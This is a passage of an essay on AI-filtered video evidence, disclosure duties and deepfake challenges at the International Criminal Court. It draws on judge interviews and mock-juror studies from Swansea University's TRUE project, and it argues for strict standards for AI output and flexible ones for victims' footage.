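The ICC prosecutor must look for evidence of both guilt and innocence, and must disclose to the defence any evidence in the office's possession or control that tends to show innocence. A video that software has filtered out is still in the office's possession, even if nobody there has watched it.

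Random checks cannot fulfil these duties, because the most important evidence for the defence may be extremely rare. Suppose five of the 100,000 discarded videos show that the accused commander was in another town on the day of the massacre. A random sample of 300 has about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. The tool may also have learned to identify relevant videos from examples that helped the prosecution. It could then find nearly all the footage of the killings but discard the videos that support the commander's alibi.

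Prosecutors should search the discarded videos for the commander's name, face, vehicle and movements. They should also let the defence run its own searches, since it knows best where the accused claims to have been. Some files could reveal a witness's identity, so these searches may have to run on the court's own computers, after staff have removed the most dangerous files.

A similar problem can begin before the material reaches the court. One judge imagined an organisation that receives 15,000 videos through an app and sends 1,000 to the prosecutor. The defence will want to see the rest, which the prosecutor does not have. The judge also worried that defence teams would lack the staff to go through so many videos. McDermott and colleagues point out that civil society groups mostly collect evidence for the prosecution, which can widen the gap between the two sides.

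Two other judges thought that digital evidence could also help defence lawyers, such as online conversations that support an alibi. Such evidence helps only if the lawyers can find it. Giving them a hard drive with 100,000 unsorted videos would satisfy a narrow reading of the disclosure duty but would not give them a fair chance. They need the same search software as the prosecution and someone who can operate it.

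### What the TRUE project found

The interviews with ICC judges were part of TRUE ("Trust in User-generated Evidence"), a research project led from Swansea University. Its researchers are testing whether the main danger of deepfakes in court is that people will dismiss real footage as fake. The project's review of international and domestic cases found that lawyers challenge videos in many ways but have so far rarely suggested that AI made them. Later work on domestic war crimes trials found that lawyers much more often dispute what a video proves about the accused.

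Suggesting without evidence that material is a deepfake has not worked well for lawyers. The lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, alleged that incriminating material might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted Reffitt. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht report in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* that the project had not yet seen the tactic in cases about mass atrocities, though that depends on whether Russia's objection to the soldier's photograph counts.

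The ICC judges did not expect vague claims of fakery to succeed. One explained that the test is "not about all doubt, it's about reasonable doubt". One thought that the party offering a video must always prove it is real, but another thought this would waste time when nobody had questioned it. Only one of the 12 judges wanted new admissibility rules. However, three had not come across the word "deepfake" before the study, and two of those first saw it in the researchers' paperwork.

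In September 2023 the project showed mock jurors a fictional trial with a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. They generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses, but they were reluctant to rely on it because the person who had filmed it was not there to testify. They mainly discussed whether the evidence was strong enough to prove guilt, and deepfakes were not central to their discussions. The abstract of *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence* also reports that judges and mock jurors both wanted other evidence to support such material.

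Warning jurors to watch for fakes may do more harm than good. In another TRUE experiment, participants received feedback on how well they had spotted deepfakes. Their accuracy did not improve, but they became more likely to suspect that later videos were fake.

These results are reassuring about the recent past, but video generators have improved a great deal since the mock trial in 2023 and the last interview in March 2025. During one interview, the researchers reassured a judge that it would be difficult to make a convincing deepfake of the kind of video that appears in these trials. Brinsa reports that in October 2026 Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the American rules committee that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. If she is right, examining the picture will no longer be enough, and experts will have to persuade jurors with a video's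 history and the evidence around it.

### Strict standards and victims' evidence

One argument against strict standards is that if courts demanded metadata and an original file, they would exclude the poorest victims' evidence most often. Their judgments would then give a distorted picture of where crimes took place. Apps such as eyeWitness to Atrocities record when and where someone filmed, but most people use an ordinary camera and share the video in ways that can strip this information. Phones with built-in credentials are likely to cost more. One ICC judge contrasted Ukraine, where nearly everyone has a smartphone, with Sudan, where many people have no electricity.

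The argument against lax standards is that a single fake could get an innocent person convicted or, if discovered on appeal, get a sound conviction overturned. Deniers would also keep using the fake long after the court had corrected the mistake, as they still use the old figure of four million deaths at Auschwitz. An ICC judge advised against relying on any single item of evidence because of what might happen on appeal.

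Courts can largely address both concerns by being strict about AI output and flexible about footage. A woman who filmed soldiers from her window cannot recover metadata that a messaging app deleted, but other witnesses, maps and satellite images can support her video. A prosecutor who used face recognition can obtain the tool's error rate or choose another whose maker will disclose it. If the party offering AI output cannot show that it is reliable and nobody can confirm it independently, the judges should exclude it.

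Under this approach, a killer may go free if a face match is the only evidence that identifies them. But a conviction on that alone would be unsafe, because large databases contain lookalikes. Small victims' groups cannot afford to validate a translation program, but they can give the court the original recordings, and the party that relies on the recordings can pay a translator to check the important passages.

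Judges should also explain in public why they accepted disputed footage, as they did in *Al Hassan*, so that anyone who calls it fake has specific evidence to answer.
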